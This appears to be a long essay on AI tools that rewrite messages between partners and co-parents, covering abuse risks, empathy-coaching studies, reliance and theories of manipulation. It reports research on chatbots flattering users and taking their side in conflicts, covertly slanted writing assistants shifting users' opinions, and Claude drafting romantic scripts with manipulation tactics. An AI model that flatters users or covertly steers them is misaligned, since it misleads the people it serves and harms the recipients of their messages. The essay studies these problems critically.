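Polite messages can do the most harm in abusive relationships. Coercive control is a pattern of threats, monitoring and pressure that one partner uses to dominate the other. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) follows the sociologist Evan Stark in treating the sustained pattern as the abuse, rather than counting separate violent incidents. Phones and location services make monitoring easy, and controlling partners usually describe wanting to know where someone is as love, worry or protection.

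A tool that checks one message at a time is likely to miss signs of abuse that are spread across many messages. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), researchers scattered signs of domestic abuse through long conversations with a chatbot. In the mildest version, the user mentions that her partner isn't keen on her going out without him, and much later that he keeps an eye on what she spends and texts a lot when she's out. Any one of these details could describe a partner who is annoying but not abusive.

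Suppose a controlling man texts his partner, "Where are you? You know I worry when you don't answer x". She replies, "Stop texting me. I'm not telling you where I am." SpeakSoftly treats commands as destructive, so it would probably let his message through and stop hers. The app would then be prompting her to speak more gently to the man controlling her.

The rewrite could also weaken her refusal. "No. You can't come to the house" might become "I'm not comfortable with you coming over right now. Could we find another time?" She is now negotiating, and he can truthfully say that she invited him to suggest a time. A tool that applies NVC mechanically makes this worse, because an NVC request must leave the other person free to say no, and a woman telling a violent ex-husband to stay away isn't making that kind of request.

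Softening messages on the recipient's side creates a different danger, because it can hide a threat. If a man writes "Go to your sister's again and you'll regret it", a filter might change this to say that he would prefer his ex-wife not to visit her sister. She would lose a warning she may need when deciding where to sleep that night. A tool on his side would also remove the threat, perhaps because he rewrote the message himself, and she would have no original to find.

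These tools may also affect what a family court sees. An abusive parent who accepts every suggestion can produce months of patient, child-centred messages, while the other parent, frightened and writing without help, looks like the hostile one. OurFamilyWizard's record leaves out the drafts, so it wouldn't show who had help. This is defensible, because the final version is what the other parent received, and people shouldn't have to answer for a draft they had the sense not to send. But it makes the record weaker evidence of what either parent is like without the software, and a judge deciding where a child should live needs to know that.

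Filters can distort the record even when they keep every original message. The ex-wife might read only the softened line about her sister and answer, "OK, noted. Thursday pickup still fine?" Months later, a lawyer could put her ex-husband's original threat next to her cheerful reply and argue that she obviously wasn't afraid of him. To prevent this, the app would have to store what she saw, and when, alongside what he sent.

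These dangers follow from how the tools work, but none of the studies discussed here measured how often they occur.

There is still a strong case for filters. A parent who shares custody with an abusive ex often can't block him, because he may be writing about a fever or a school trip. Without a filter, she has to read every insult to find out whether her son needs picking up. Kennedy, BestInterest's founder, came to dread the sound of a new message, and someone who has lived with violence may react much worse. Sparing her that several times a day is a real benefit, and it's hard to tell her to keep reading abuse for the sake of accuracy.

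Keeping the original message is the obvious safeguard, but how the app displays it matters. The design in *Detoxifying Toxic Communication* (2026) puts the original and rewritten text side by side, which makes lost meaning easy to spot. But it would also expose a victim of abuse to every insult the rewrite was meant to remove. BestInterest hides the original until the user chooses to open it. This protects her from the insults, but she can't know which originals contain a threat unless the filter flags them.

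A filter could do that without repeating the words, with a note such as "This message contains a threat about visiting your sister." It could also refuse to soften threats, but it would still miss threats that only she would recognise, such as a casual mention of the street she just moved to. A friend or a domestic-violence advocate could read the originals for her, much as Kennedy's former coworker did for him, as long as they read each one soon after it arrives.

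## Does the sender change, or only the text?

Suppose Mia's mother accepts suggested rewrites for a year and then stops using the tool. Her next message might be calmer than her old ones, because she has seen hundreds of examples of how to complain without insulting anyone. Or it might be as harsh as ever, because the software did the rewording and she never practised it.

She could learn to phrase things gently and stay furious with Mia's father, or calm down and still write clumsily. Researchers have studied both kinds of change, but mostly in people writing to strangers, chatbots or employers.

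### Learning to express empathy

The best evidence that AI can teach this skill comes from a study by Kumar and colleagues. Its 968 participants matched the US population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each participant had three text chats of about four minutes in which they comforted a person in distress, played by GPT-4o, such as someone who had lost a job or a parent. Participants wrote every message themselves.

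The researchers randomly assigned people to groups that did different things after the first and second chats. Some people went straight to the next chat. Others watched short clips of a human communication coach, received about 120 words of written feedback from an AI coach, or did both. The AI coach had read their conversation and could answer questions about it. It most often told people to acknowledge feelings, hold back advice and encourage the other person to say more.

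GPT-4o then scored the conversations. It gave credit for encouraging the other person to talk, acknowledging feelings and showing understanding. It took points off for giving unrequested advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing feelings.

| Training between chats | Gain in empathy score (standard deviations) | People who improved by more than measurement error would explain |
|---|---|---|
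| None | Comparison group | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| AI coach and videos | 1.26 | 26.3% |

These are large average gains for a session of about 20 minutes. The results in the last column are less impressive, but a four-minute chat is a noisy measure of skill, so it probably missed some real improvement.

The score also favours the AI coach, because the coach taught the same six behaviours that the score counts, and GPT-4o did both the coaching and the scoring. Kumar and colleagues therefore asked 150 people to compare pairs of conversations and pick the one that would make someone feel more heard. They chose the higher-scoring conversation 73% of the time when the scores differed by five points, but only 51% of the time when they differed by one. The AI coach raised scores by 2.9 points on average. Kumar and colleagues estimate that an observer would prefer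 the later conversation about two-thirds of the time after a gain of that size. However, their regression predicts only 65% for a five-point gap and implies about 58% for 2.9 points, so many recipients might not notice the difference.

Coached participants used a complete phrase recommended by the coach in only 1.3% of conversations, though about a quarter of conversations contained a three-word fragment such as "it sounds like". Their messages also stayed far more varied than those of AI models doing the same task. This variety matters in close relationships because a recipient would quickly notice a stock phrase.

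The participants had no quarrel with the person they were comforting, which made their task much easier than Mia's mother's. Kumar and colleagues say their experiment doesn't cover partners, relatives or close friends. They also tested people within minutes of the feedback, so we don't know whether the skill lasted until the next day.

### Feeling empathy and showing it

Kumar and colleagues also found almost no connection between how empathetic people said they were and how much empathy their messages expressed. Scores on two empathy questionnaires explained at most 0.4% of the variation in performance. People's reports of how much they had empathised in a particular chat did no better.

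Participants also judged their own messages poorly. In 87% of cases they rated themselves as having shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", while GPT-4o gave those ratings in 9%. That gap depends partly on how strictly GPT-4o rated. The lack of correlation between the two sets of ratings is stronger evidence, because a strict rater would still have ranked the better messages higher.

This result supports describing AI rewriting as translation. If people who care don't reliably express it in words, a cold message is weak evidence of a cold sender, and help with wording could make the message reflect the sender's feelings more accurately. But it also means we can't infer much about whether people feel more from an improvement in their wording. The coach didn't try to make people care more. And because the person in distress was a character played by AI, the participants may have felt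 less than they would for a friend.

### Reappraising a situation and suppressing anger

A calm message can come from someone who is no longer very angry or from someone who is hiding their anger. In Gross's terms, reappraisal changes the emotion, while suppression changes only its expression.

Mia's mother might consider that the father could have been stuck in traffic, become less angry, and write "Can you let me know next time?" She might also write the same words while still convinced that he doesn't care about his daughter. He can't tell the difference from the text, but he may well notice it when they meet on Saturday.

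A tool that only replaces wording does something close to suppression on the sender's behalf. It can still prompt reappraisal if she thinks about the suggestion. Reading "I was worried about her" might make her realise that worry was behind her anger, but she misses that chance if she taps "Apply to Draft" without reading it. The man in Chan and colleagues' interviews who restrained himself during arguments and felt wronged afterwards seems to have been suppressing his anger, and a rewriting tool could leave other people feeling wronged too.

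Li and Shih, in *Managing Anger*, tested whether a chatbot's manner affects how well it helps people reappraise events that upset them. In the study, 1,208 full-time US workers described a recent incident at work that had made them angry, then discussed it with GPT-4o. The chatbot tried to help them see the incident differently, for instance by suggesting that an annoying colleague might have personal problems. For some participants, it also offered what Li and Shih call emotional validation, which meant naming their emotion, telling them it was legitimate and claiming to share it.

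They also varied what participants believed about the chatbot. Some knew it was AI, while others thought they were talking to an expert called Emily Carter, who had a fake LinkedIn profile. The table shows how far anger fell on a seven-point scale.

| What participants believed | Reappraisal only | Validation and reappraisal |
|---|---|---|
| They were talking to AI | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| They were talking to a human expert | 1.24 | 1.49 |

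When people knew it was AI, validation reduced their anger by a further 0.26 points (p = 0.033). This effect was small, about 0.18 standard deviations, and validation did not significantly change a broader measure of negative emotion.

We can't tell how much of the 0.92 came from reappraisal, because every participant received it and no group went without a chat. Some of their anger may have faded while they wrote the required 80 or more words about the incident and waited 30 to 50 seconds for each of at least five replies.

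No human expert took part in the study, although UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* says the validating bot performed at essentially the same level as a human expert who stuck to the facts. Li and Shih also excluded 87 people who didn't believe that Emily Carter was human, so those who remained in the groups told she was human may have been more trusting than the people who knew they were talking to AI.

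The experiment gives modest support to tools that acknowledge the sender's anger before suggesting new wording, as SpeakSoftly's guided modes do. But no participant had to write to the colleague afterwards, and Li and Shih measured anger again only once, right after the chat.

People use chatbots for reappraisal in close relationships. Wan and Hwang interviewed a woman who had lost all her money to a scam and felt that her parents were blaming her. AI suggested that they were worried. She later explained her feelings to them, and the tension eased. A blind man's parents had kept him from his grandfather's funeral. He assumed they saw him as a burden until AI suggested that they had feared the grief and the crowd would be too much for him.

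In both cases the AI was guessing about people from only one side's account. A generous guess can reduce anger whether or not it is true. If Mia's father doesn't take pickups seriously, imagining him stuck in traffic may calm her mother without getting Mia picked up. A few of Wan and Hwang's interviewees similarly worried that AI's tendency to avoid conflict could hide deeper problems.

### What users think the tools do to them

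*From Text to Self* (Fu, Foell and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence about how AI writing tools affect people's sense of themselves. For one week in 2023, participants used ChatGPT, Grammarly or similar tools on their real messages and kept diaries. The researchers analysed 226 diary entries and interviewed participants before and after the week.

Participants rated their satisfaction with the tools at 7.1 out of 10 on average. They were significantly less satisfied when writing to people close to them (6.3) than in formal relationships (7.6). Several complained that the tools exaggerated their emotions. One said friends would know that such an expressive message wasn't really from them. Another said ChatGPT had helped them write a reply while in distress, which they would otherwise have put off for about two days.

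Some participants expected the tools to change them. One thought that people who keep sending supportive messages would start to see themselves as more supportive. Fu and colleagues connect this with self-perception theory, which holds that people infer their attitudes partly from their own behaviour. The theory would also fit the gun-policy experiment, in which assisted senders became more willing to respect opponents, although the effect was gone after three months.

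The theory may not apply to someone who gives the tool the credit. A woman who sends a patient message she could never have written herself may attribute the patience to ChatGPT and not see herself as more patient. One of Wan and Hwang's interviewees sounded like a good communicator with AI, but wondered whether that was really her and whether people would accept her without it.

Several participants in Fu and colleagues' study feared becoming dependent but also felt they were learning. One wondered whether someone who sounds so good in writing could live up to it in person. These are guesses after a week with much older models, and only 29 of the entries were about high-stakes messages to friends, relatives or other people in informal relationships. Fu and colleagues didn't interview the recipients, so the study can't show what happened to the relationships.

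### After the AI help stops

Researchers have measured how well people do other kinds of writing and problem-solving on their own after using AI, with mixed results. *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) has the most encouraging result for tools that supply text. People practised writing cover letters, some with an AI tool that produced improved versions. Those who used the tool improved more in their later writing than those who practised without it, although other people had predicted they would learn less. Just seeing an AI-written example helped as much as using the tool.

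This suggests that people can learn from ready-made text by treating it as an example. A good complaint may be as teachable as a good cover letter, since both follow a pattern. But someone practising cover letters is trying to improve, while Mia's mother may just want to send her message.

What people learn also seems to depend on how they use AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Only a randomly chosen group could use AI. A week later, everyone took a test and wrote another essay without AI. Those who had been allowed to use it the first time scored 0.21 standard deviations higher on the test and 0.24 higher on the essay.

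Students who had mainly asked AI to explain things kept their advantage. Those who had mainly asked it to write for them submitted better essays in the first session, but their unaided essays a week later were no better than those of students without AI. This is weak evidence against full drafts, because the second group made up only 9% of AI users, or about seven students. They also chose to use AI that way, so they may have been less interested in the topic from the start.

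Results were less favourable for logic puzzles. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who requested AI help did worse once it was gone. People who find puzzles hard are more likely to ask for help, so the researchers used a statistical model to separate initial ability from later change. In that model, people who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites studies in several fields in which people who practised with unrestricted AI help did worse on later unaided tests than people who practised without it.

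None of these tasks involves being angry with someone. A person can know how to phrase a complaint and still lose that ability in a fight, as several of Chan and colleagues' interviewees described. Testing people unaided while they are calm could therefore miss the most important skill, which is phrasing a complaint well while angry.

### Reliance in personal messages

There is even less evidence on whether people come to depend on AI for personal messages. *PAUSE* (2026), a self-reflection questionnaire about reliance on AI, includes an item on having AI write the first draft of personal or sensitive messages. Answers to such questions could eventually show how common the habit is, but they wouldn't prove that people had lost the skill, because someone who always starts with an AI draft may still be able to write without one.

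About half of Wan and Hwang's interviewees felt that AI had helped their relationships, and these people tended to use it less over time. Some said they had learned enough to manage alone. One man who had asked AI about each move while courting his girlfriend now felt able to handle similar situations himself. Others cut back because they feared becoming dependent. People who saw little effect on their relationships mostly wanted to keep using it, for help with particular conversations or for comfort.

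If using AI simply made people dependent on it, we would expect the opposite. But these interviewees mostly wanted advice and wrote their own messages, so we can't infer much from their experience about people who send AI's wording. They may also need less help because a difficult period has passed, and nobody tested the messages they write without AI.

*Delegating Before Learning* (Ren and Cho, 2026) describes how reliance on AI could grow. Someone who doubts their writing asks AI to do it, gets less practice, and so has even more reason to ask next time. When the message goes well, they gain confidence in the tool instead of in themselves. Ren and Cho interviewed 12 students, who named low confidence as a reason for using AI. The researchers didn't follow anyone over time, and they acknowledge that the rest of the cycle is a hypothesis.

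The students also used AI much less with friends than with staff. They reported using it with 62 of the 80 staff contacts or groups they described (77.5%), but with only 6 of 30 peer contacts or groups (20%). If that pattern is typical, people are more likely to lose the ability to write to a professor than to a friend.

### Asking for a rewrite or supplying one

An AI tool can either ask the sender to improve the message herself or give her better wording. The argument for asking is that she learns by working out what to change. Ren and Cho make this argument about emails to instructors. They say that a student who writes without AI and is unsure of the right tone looks for an example and learns from it, whereas a student who dislikes a sentence in an AI draft just deletes it. They predict that heavy users will still recognise a good email but become less able to write one.

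No experiment seems to have tested that prediction on personal messages. The closest comparisons each leave out something important.

| Comparison | Who tested it | Result | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bare warning against guidance with suggested wording | Chan and colleagues, with couples | The friendly guide scored higher than the warning on two of three measures | A test without the app |
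| AI coaching against videos or no training | Kumar and colleagues, with people comforting AI characters | Coaching produced larger gains than videos | A group with ready-made replies |
| Practice with an AI writing tool against practice without it | Lira and colleagues, with cover letters | People who practised with the tool improved more | Personal messages |
| AI explanations against AI drafting | Contractor and Reyes, with student essays | Students who used AI for explanations kept their gains | Random assignment to each use |

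One SpeakSoftly user said they remembered hurtful phrases the app had pointed out and avoided them in later conflicts. But every participant tried all three modes, so we can't attribute this specifically to the warnings or to the suggested wording.

The cover-letter result is evidence against the assumption that supplied text prevents learning. It doesn't show that tapping "Apply to Draft" teaches anything, because people may learn from an example only if they read it closely. A tool could encourage close reading by showing the original beside the suggestion and explaining each change.

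A tool could also supply wording at first and gradually stop. Young adults interviewed for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026) wanted something like this. They saw AI's suggestions as material to adapt, and one compared phasing out the help to taking off training wheels. For Mia's mother, the app might write full suggestions for a month, then only highlight "again" and prompt her to consider how the father might read it.

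She may not choose that app. Ren and Cho point out that the benefits of a tool that makes people try first appear over many messages, while people choose their tools one message at a time. At six in the evening, with Mia still waiting at school, she will find it hard to resist the button that writes the message for her.

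## When rewriting becomes manipulation

A button that writes a message for Mia's mother influences what she says and, through her, what Mia's father thinks and does. That alone doesn't make it manipulative. A friend who tells her to sleep on it also influences both parents, and most people would call that friend helpful. They would feel differently if the friend gave the same advice because he wanted her to miss a court deadline. Philosophers disagree about what distinguishes the two cases, and their accounts lead to different conclusions about rewriting tools.

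### Hidden influence, trickery and pressure

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. On their account, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by exploiting a weakness in how that person decides. The influence is hidden if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what affected their decision.

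Persuasion and coercion are both more open than manipulation. Persuasion offers reasons the other person can weigh, and coercion leaves only one reasonable option. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation, as when someone gets a partner to clean the house by falsely saying that their mother is coming to visit. A manipulator can also influence someone's desires and emotions without creating a false belief.

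A nudge is a change to the setting in which people make a choice, meant to influence what they choose. Susser and colleagues think only some nudges are manipulative. A nutrition label is not, because it is in plain sight and helps people think. Putting healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria plausibly is, because it relies on a bias that diners don't notice, but it may still be justified if it does enough good.

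Guilt trips and nagging are hard to explain if manipulation is hidden influence, since the target usually notices them. Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is a failed attempt at a hidden one. That explanation doesn't fit a teenager nagging for a new phone, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), because the teenager isn't trying to hide the pressure.

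*Interpersonal Manipulation* describes the view that manipulation is a form of trickery as the most influential account, though it criticises that view. The philosopher Robert Noggle defended a version in 1996. He held that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation, and that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards. On this view, telling Mia's father that she sat crying on the school steps for an hour isn't manipulation if she did, because he ought to feel bad. If she spent the hour happily playing with friends, the message tricks him into guilt he doesn't deserve.

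Some philosophers describe manipulation as pressure, because nagging and sulking can manipulate people without tricking them. The manipulator makes refusing unpleasant, but not enough to count as coercion. Most of these philosophers think manipulation also takes other forms. Counting both trickery and pressure as manipulation covers more cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common.

Softening a message can replace pressure with deception. "Once more and I call my lawyer" openly threatens Mia's father. The NVC version drops the threat and says that Mia's mother was worried. If she was only furious, he may agree to the noon deadline out of sympathy for a worry she never felt.

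It is harder to say whether anyone has manipulated him. Some defenders of the trickery account think a manipulator must regard the belief or emotion as faulty, while others think it only has to be faulty. On the first view, a mother who taps "Apply to Draft" without noticing the invented worry has misled him without manipulating him.

A lot of harmless influence doesn't work by giving people reasons. It would be odd to call dressing up for a first date manipulation, even though one good outfit is poor evidence of what someone is like day to day. Fixing a clumsy sentence seems similar. The comparison gets weaker as the software changes more of the message, because the recipient may take the wording of an apology, unlike an outfit, as evidence that the sender is sorry.

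### Autonomy

Critics of manipulation usually object that it undermines autonomy, which here means acting on values you endorse. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, describes three ways a conversation with an AI model can undermine autonomy. Someone may come away with false beliefs, adopt value judgements that aren't really their own, or act in ways that don't fit their values.

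All three could happen to Mia's mother. A chatbot might convince her that the father skipped the pickup on purpose. It might call him a bad parent, and she might accept that without asking herself what a good parent owes a child. Or she might see the situation clearly, want him to stay close to Mia, and still send a cold draft because she has no time to fix it.

Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean principles that guide someone across many situations, not passing preferences. A pop-up that interrupts a mother as she writes an insult to her child's father can therefore support her autonomy even though she wants to send it, as long as she also wants to be someone who doesn't insult him.

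Philosophers who defend relational autonomy, such as Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, add that people develop the ability to reflect on their values partly through other people. A sister who asks Mia's mother "Are you angry, or are you hurt?" isn't intruding on a decision the mother should have made alone. On this view, outside help with a message is normal, and the important question is whether it leaves her better able to work out what she thinks and stand by it.

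The relational view also applies to the father. What Mia's mother writes helps him decide how much to rely on her, when to compromise and when to get his own lawyer. A false picture of her feelings can damage his autonomy even if she freely chose every word.

A rewriting tool can steer a relationship in three main ways. The provider can use it to steer the sender, the sender can use it to steer the recipient, or its defaults can steer both of them without anyone intending it.

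### A suggestion the sender can refuse

OurFamilyWizard's Writing Assistant is clearly not manipulative under any of the three accounts. The company advertises the tool's purpose, and the parent reads the new wording before sending it and can refuse it without penalty. A pop-up that interrupts an angry message is also closer to a nutrition label than to placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria, because it prompts her to think.

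The verdict would change if the provider had a secret goal. For example, a co-parenting company could notice that parents cancelled their subscriptions once they got along, and adjust its suggestions to keep their disputes alive. Mia's mother could still read every suggestion and press "Ignore", but this would be manipulation by hidden influence because she couldn't easily find out why she was getting those suggestions.

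People can miss a slant even in wording they can see. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while the others had an assistant built on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to argue for one side.

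People whose writing assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good for society. An assistant with the opposite slant had an equally large opposite effect. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. These shifts were small (about 0.2 standard deviations in each direction), but they came from a few minutes of writing.

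Laziness explains only part of the result. The slant had more effect on people who rushed, but it also affected those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences. On average, people wrote 63% of their sentences without any help from the assistant and took only 11.5% entirely from it. Only 30% of the people who probably disagreed with the assistant recognised that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 10% of those who agreed with it.

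*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two further experiments, with 2,582 people, in which attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* lists the death penalty and voting rights for felons among the topics. Mor Naaman, who worked on the 2023 experiment, told the magazine that this is "the subtlest of manipulations". Susser and colleagues define influence as manipulation only if someone intends it. The researchers intended to influence participants, but a company whose model leans one way by accident would not be manipulating its users under this definition.

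These experiments were very different from a quarrel. Jakesch and colleagues gave their assistant a much stronger slant than a commercial product would probably have, and chose a topic on which few people have firm views. Mia's mother has a firm opinion about missed pickups, but someone three months into a relationship who is unsure whether a partner's moods are a problem may be easier to sway. Nobody seems to have tested whether suggested wording changes what people think of their partners.

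### One side of the story

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her boyfriend has cancelled three dates in a row and asks for a breakup text. His mother is ill, but he hasn't told his girlfriend, so she can't tell the chatbot. The chatbot can write a kind, clear message, but she might not have decided to break up if she had asked him why he cancelled.

Chatbots' tendency to take the user's side makes this worse. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 Reddit posts by people whom other Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

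The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. After eight exchanges, the people whose actions it had affirmed rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

In two other experiments, people imagined being in a conflict, read one AI reply about it and then wrote their own message to the other person. Of those who read a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50% of those who read a flattering one. Having people write their own messages, as supporters of AI coaching recommend, therefore doesn't protect the recipient if the AI flatters the writer.

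Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that AI had. People trusted the reply less when they thought AI had written it, but the flattery affected their judgement about as much either way. A friendlier tone made no significant difference.

The experiments lack a neutral condition, so they can't separate the harm done by flattery from the good done by criticism. Cheng and colleagues left it out partly because people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval. A chatbot that simply writes the breakup text the woman asked for may likewise seem to agree with her. The experiments also measured what people intended to do right after the conversation, not whether they actually apologised.

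Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 real conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked the company's chatbot, Claude, what to do in their lives. An automatic grader found flattery in 25% of the conversations about relationships, compared with 9% overall. One common pattern was for Claude to agree, based only on the user's account, that the other person was in the wrong.

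People pushed back against Claude's answers most often when the subject was relationships, and Claude flattered people in 18% of conversations with pushback, compared with 9% of those without. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented relationship scenarios. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 flattered people about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6 in a test built from conversations in which older versions had given in. Other things changed between the two models, and Anthropic was grading its own product with its own model, but the result suggests that this flattery can be reduced.

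Nobody has manipulated the boyfriend in this case. The text may be honest, and he can reply that his mother is ill. If manipulation requires intent, nobody has manipulated the woman either, but she has lost some autonomy because she acted on incomplete information.

A better assistant would ask whether he had explained the cancellations, but it shouldn't insist on an answer before helping. She may have reasons she hasn't mentioned. If she is afraid of him, for example, she shouldn't have to argue his side to get help leaving him.

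### Regretted messages in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for losses of autonomy in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. People's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly used Claude models to rate whether a conversation *could* distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

For each kind of distortion, fewer than one in a thousand conversations showed severe potential. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

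When people handed over actions to Claude, they most often did so in personal relationships, and Claude most often wrote them a complete script. In one group of conversations, users came back 50 to 100 times or more for romantic messages to send word for word. Claude also gave them emojis, estimates of their chances, instructions such as "wait 3–4 hours", and what the researchers describe as psychological manipulation tactics.

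Some of these people later wished they hadn't sent the messages. The researchers found signs of this kind of harm in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. In one group of about 50, users had sent partners, exes and relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached. They expressed regret in phrases such as "it wasn't me", and often reported that the other person had rejected or blocked them. The phrases come from AI-written summaries that avoid exact quotes.

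The 0.018% is a share of all conversations in the study, including an enormous number about code and other matters, so it doesn't show how often people regret AI-drafted messages. Nobody counted how many people sent a personal message that Claude had written. The figure also leaves out people who regretted a message but didn't go back to tell a chatbot. On the other hand, people also regret messages they wrote alone, and the study doesn't compare the two.

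We can learn even less from the study about harm to recipients. Before rating the conversations, the researchers filtered out those in which users showed malicious intent, since they didn't think a model should empower such people. This filter makes sense for a study of users' autonomy, but it removed many conversations in which people were using Claude to manipulate someone else.

Users also seem to like the conversations that carry these risks. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got more approval than average. Someone who wants a script is pleased to get one, and may have doubts only after the other person replies.

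### Empathy feigned to win a concession

Now suppose Mia's father wants to have her on Christmas Eve, when it's her mother's turn. He doesn't much care how her mother is doing, but he knows she is exhausted. He asks ChatGPT for a text that sounds as if he understands, and sends: "You've carried so much this month, and I don't think I've ever thanked you. Would it help if I took Mia on Christmas Eve?"

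This is manipulation on the trickery account, because he wants her to believe in a concern he doesn't have. It's also manipulation on the hidden influence account, because he exploits her tiredness and hides what he is doing. The message puts hardly any pressure on her, and a tone checker would presumably approve of it.

It is also what the NVC trainer meant by "weaponizing" the method. Another trainer whom Wolfe and colleagues interviewed stressed that the point is not to coerce someone "into my agenda". Software can supply NVC's format, but it can't check the sender's attitude. If the father really were grateful and worried about her, there would be nothing wrong with sending the same text.

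Most senders have mixed motives. He might feel some sympathy and also want to have Mia on Christmas Eve. A rough test is whether the message would still work if she knew why he sent it. "I know you're worn out, and I'd also love to have Mia that night" passes because it tells her both motives, which she needs to know to decide. The original message fails if she would say no after learning that he included the gratitude only to soften her up.

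People feigned sympathy to get what they wanted long before AI rewriting tools existed, but the tools make this possible for people who couldn't have managed it before. Susser and colleagues argue that digital technology suits manipulation because the data people leave behind reveals their particular weaknesses. A chatbot that can search years of text messages could tell the sender which appeals the recipient gave in to last time, though a good mediator might look for the same pattern to protect the recipient.

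### Covert filters

Filters that soften incoming messages can mislead the sender. A father who installs BestInterest knows that he is reading summaries and can open the originals, so the filter influences him openly. Mia's mother doesn't know that he is reading summaries. She may think her warning about the lawyer reached him in her own words, and decide how firmly to write next time on that basis.

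Whether he has manipulated her depends on what he is trying to do. If he only wants to stop dreading his phone, he hasn't set out to influence her decisions. If he uses the filter so that she will keep explaining herself to him after he has stopped reading, he is tricking her.

A filter is much worse when the recipient doesn't know about it. A messaging app might soften arguments by default without telling users, or the father's new girlfriend might set up his phone to make texts from Mia's mother sound a little colder. He would then form his opinion of Mia's mother from words she never wrote, and he would have no reason to look for the originals. This is a clear case of hidden influence, even if the filter was set up with good intentions.

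*Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* suggests how easily an AI system could change people's impressions of each other. In its experiment, participants watched videos of people alongside a prototype's estimates of those people's emotions. When the researchers skewed the estimates, participants' impressions of the people's feelings, words and actions shifted the same way, overriding their own judgement. The prototype labelled faces rather than rewriting messages, but a message filter that added a note such as "She seems hostile today" would do something similar.

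### Defaults that nobody chose for their effect

A tool can change a relationship without anyone wanting it to. Suppose a tool that rewrites messages between Mia's parents ends each one by inviting a reply, because testers found this friendlier. After a year, her father is used to negotiating pickups that a court order has already settled, even though no one tricked or pressured either parent.

Commercial incentives can produce this pattern. In both Sharma and colleagues' ratings and Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people preferred, at least at first, help that may serve them badly. In the live experiment, people were 13% more inclined to return to the flattering chatbot. A company that trains its model on users' approval could end up with one that takes the sender's side in every quarrel, even if nobody at the company intends to harm the recipients.

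One defence is that providers can't choose a neutral default, because any suggested message will be warmer or colder than another. Defenders of nudges make the same argument about how cafeterias arrange food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a man on a packed subway train, who can't avoid bumping into people but isn't thereby entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

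A provider becomes responsible for a default's effects only when it picks the default for an effect that users would object to, or learns of such an effect and keeps the default because it's good for business. It then can't quite say that nobody intended the effect. Otherwise, "manipulation" is probably the wrong word, and the better complaint is that the company didn't check what effects its default had.

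### The defence from free choice

Makers of these tools can reply that the sender decides. Mia's mother can reject any suggestion, and taking the tool away would also override her choice to use it. Susser and colleagues' account gives this reply some support, since people who know about an influence can allow for it when they decide. Jakesch and colleagues also found that about a quarter of the people they gave an assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and that people accepted fewer when they disagreed with it.

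A pause probably improves Mia's mother's decision, even when she is angry. The most obvious objection is that people use these tools when anger has left their judgement at its worst, but she would be just as angry without the tool and might send the insult. Anger is more of a problem when she has to check a rewrite for a missing warning.

A second objection is that refusing a sentence doesn't remove its influence. Jakesch and colleagues' participants wrote most of their own sentences, but their opinions still shifted on average. Being free to refuse also protects a sender only from wording she recognises as wrong, and many people send suggestions unedited, as they did in the chat-room experiment.

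The most serious objection is that the recipient has no choice. Mia's mother was free to refuse the rewrite, but that doesn't help Mia's father if it misleads him. The sender's freedom to refuse is therefore best as a defence against the charge that providers manipulate senders, and it hardly answers the charge that senders manipulate recipients.

### Consent for two people

One trainer whom Wolfe and colleagues interviewed always asks new trainees for permission before practising NVC with them, and invites them to interrupt if it starts to feel like something being done *to* them. The researchers used Im and colleagues' framework of affirmative consent to turn this concern into questions for designers. The last column of the table extends these questions to the recipient.

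| Consent should be | Wolfe and colleagues' questions about the user | A matching question about the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Did she choose the tool, and allow it to collect emotional data? | Did he agree to let it process the messages he sent her? |
| Informed | Does she know it may change her language and behaviour? | Does he know that some of the words may not be hers? |
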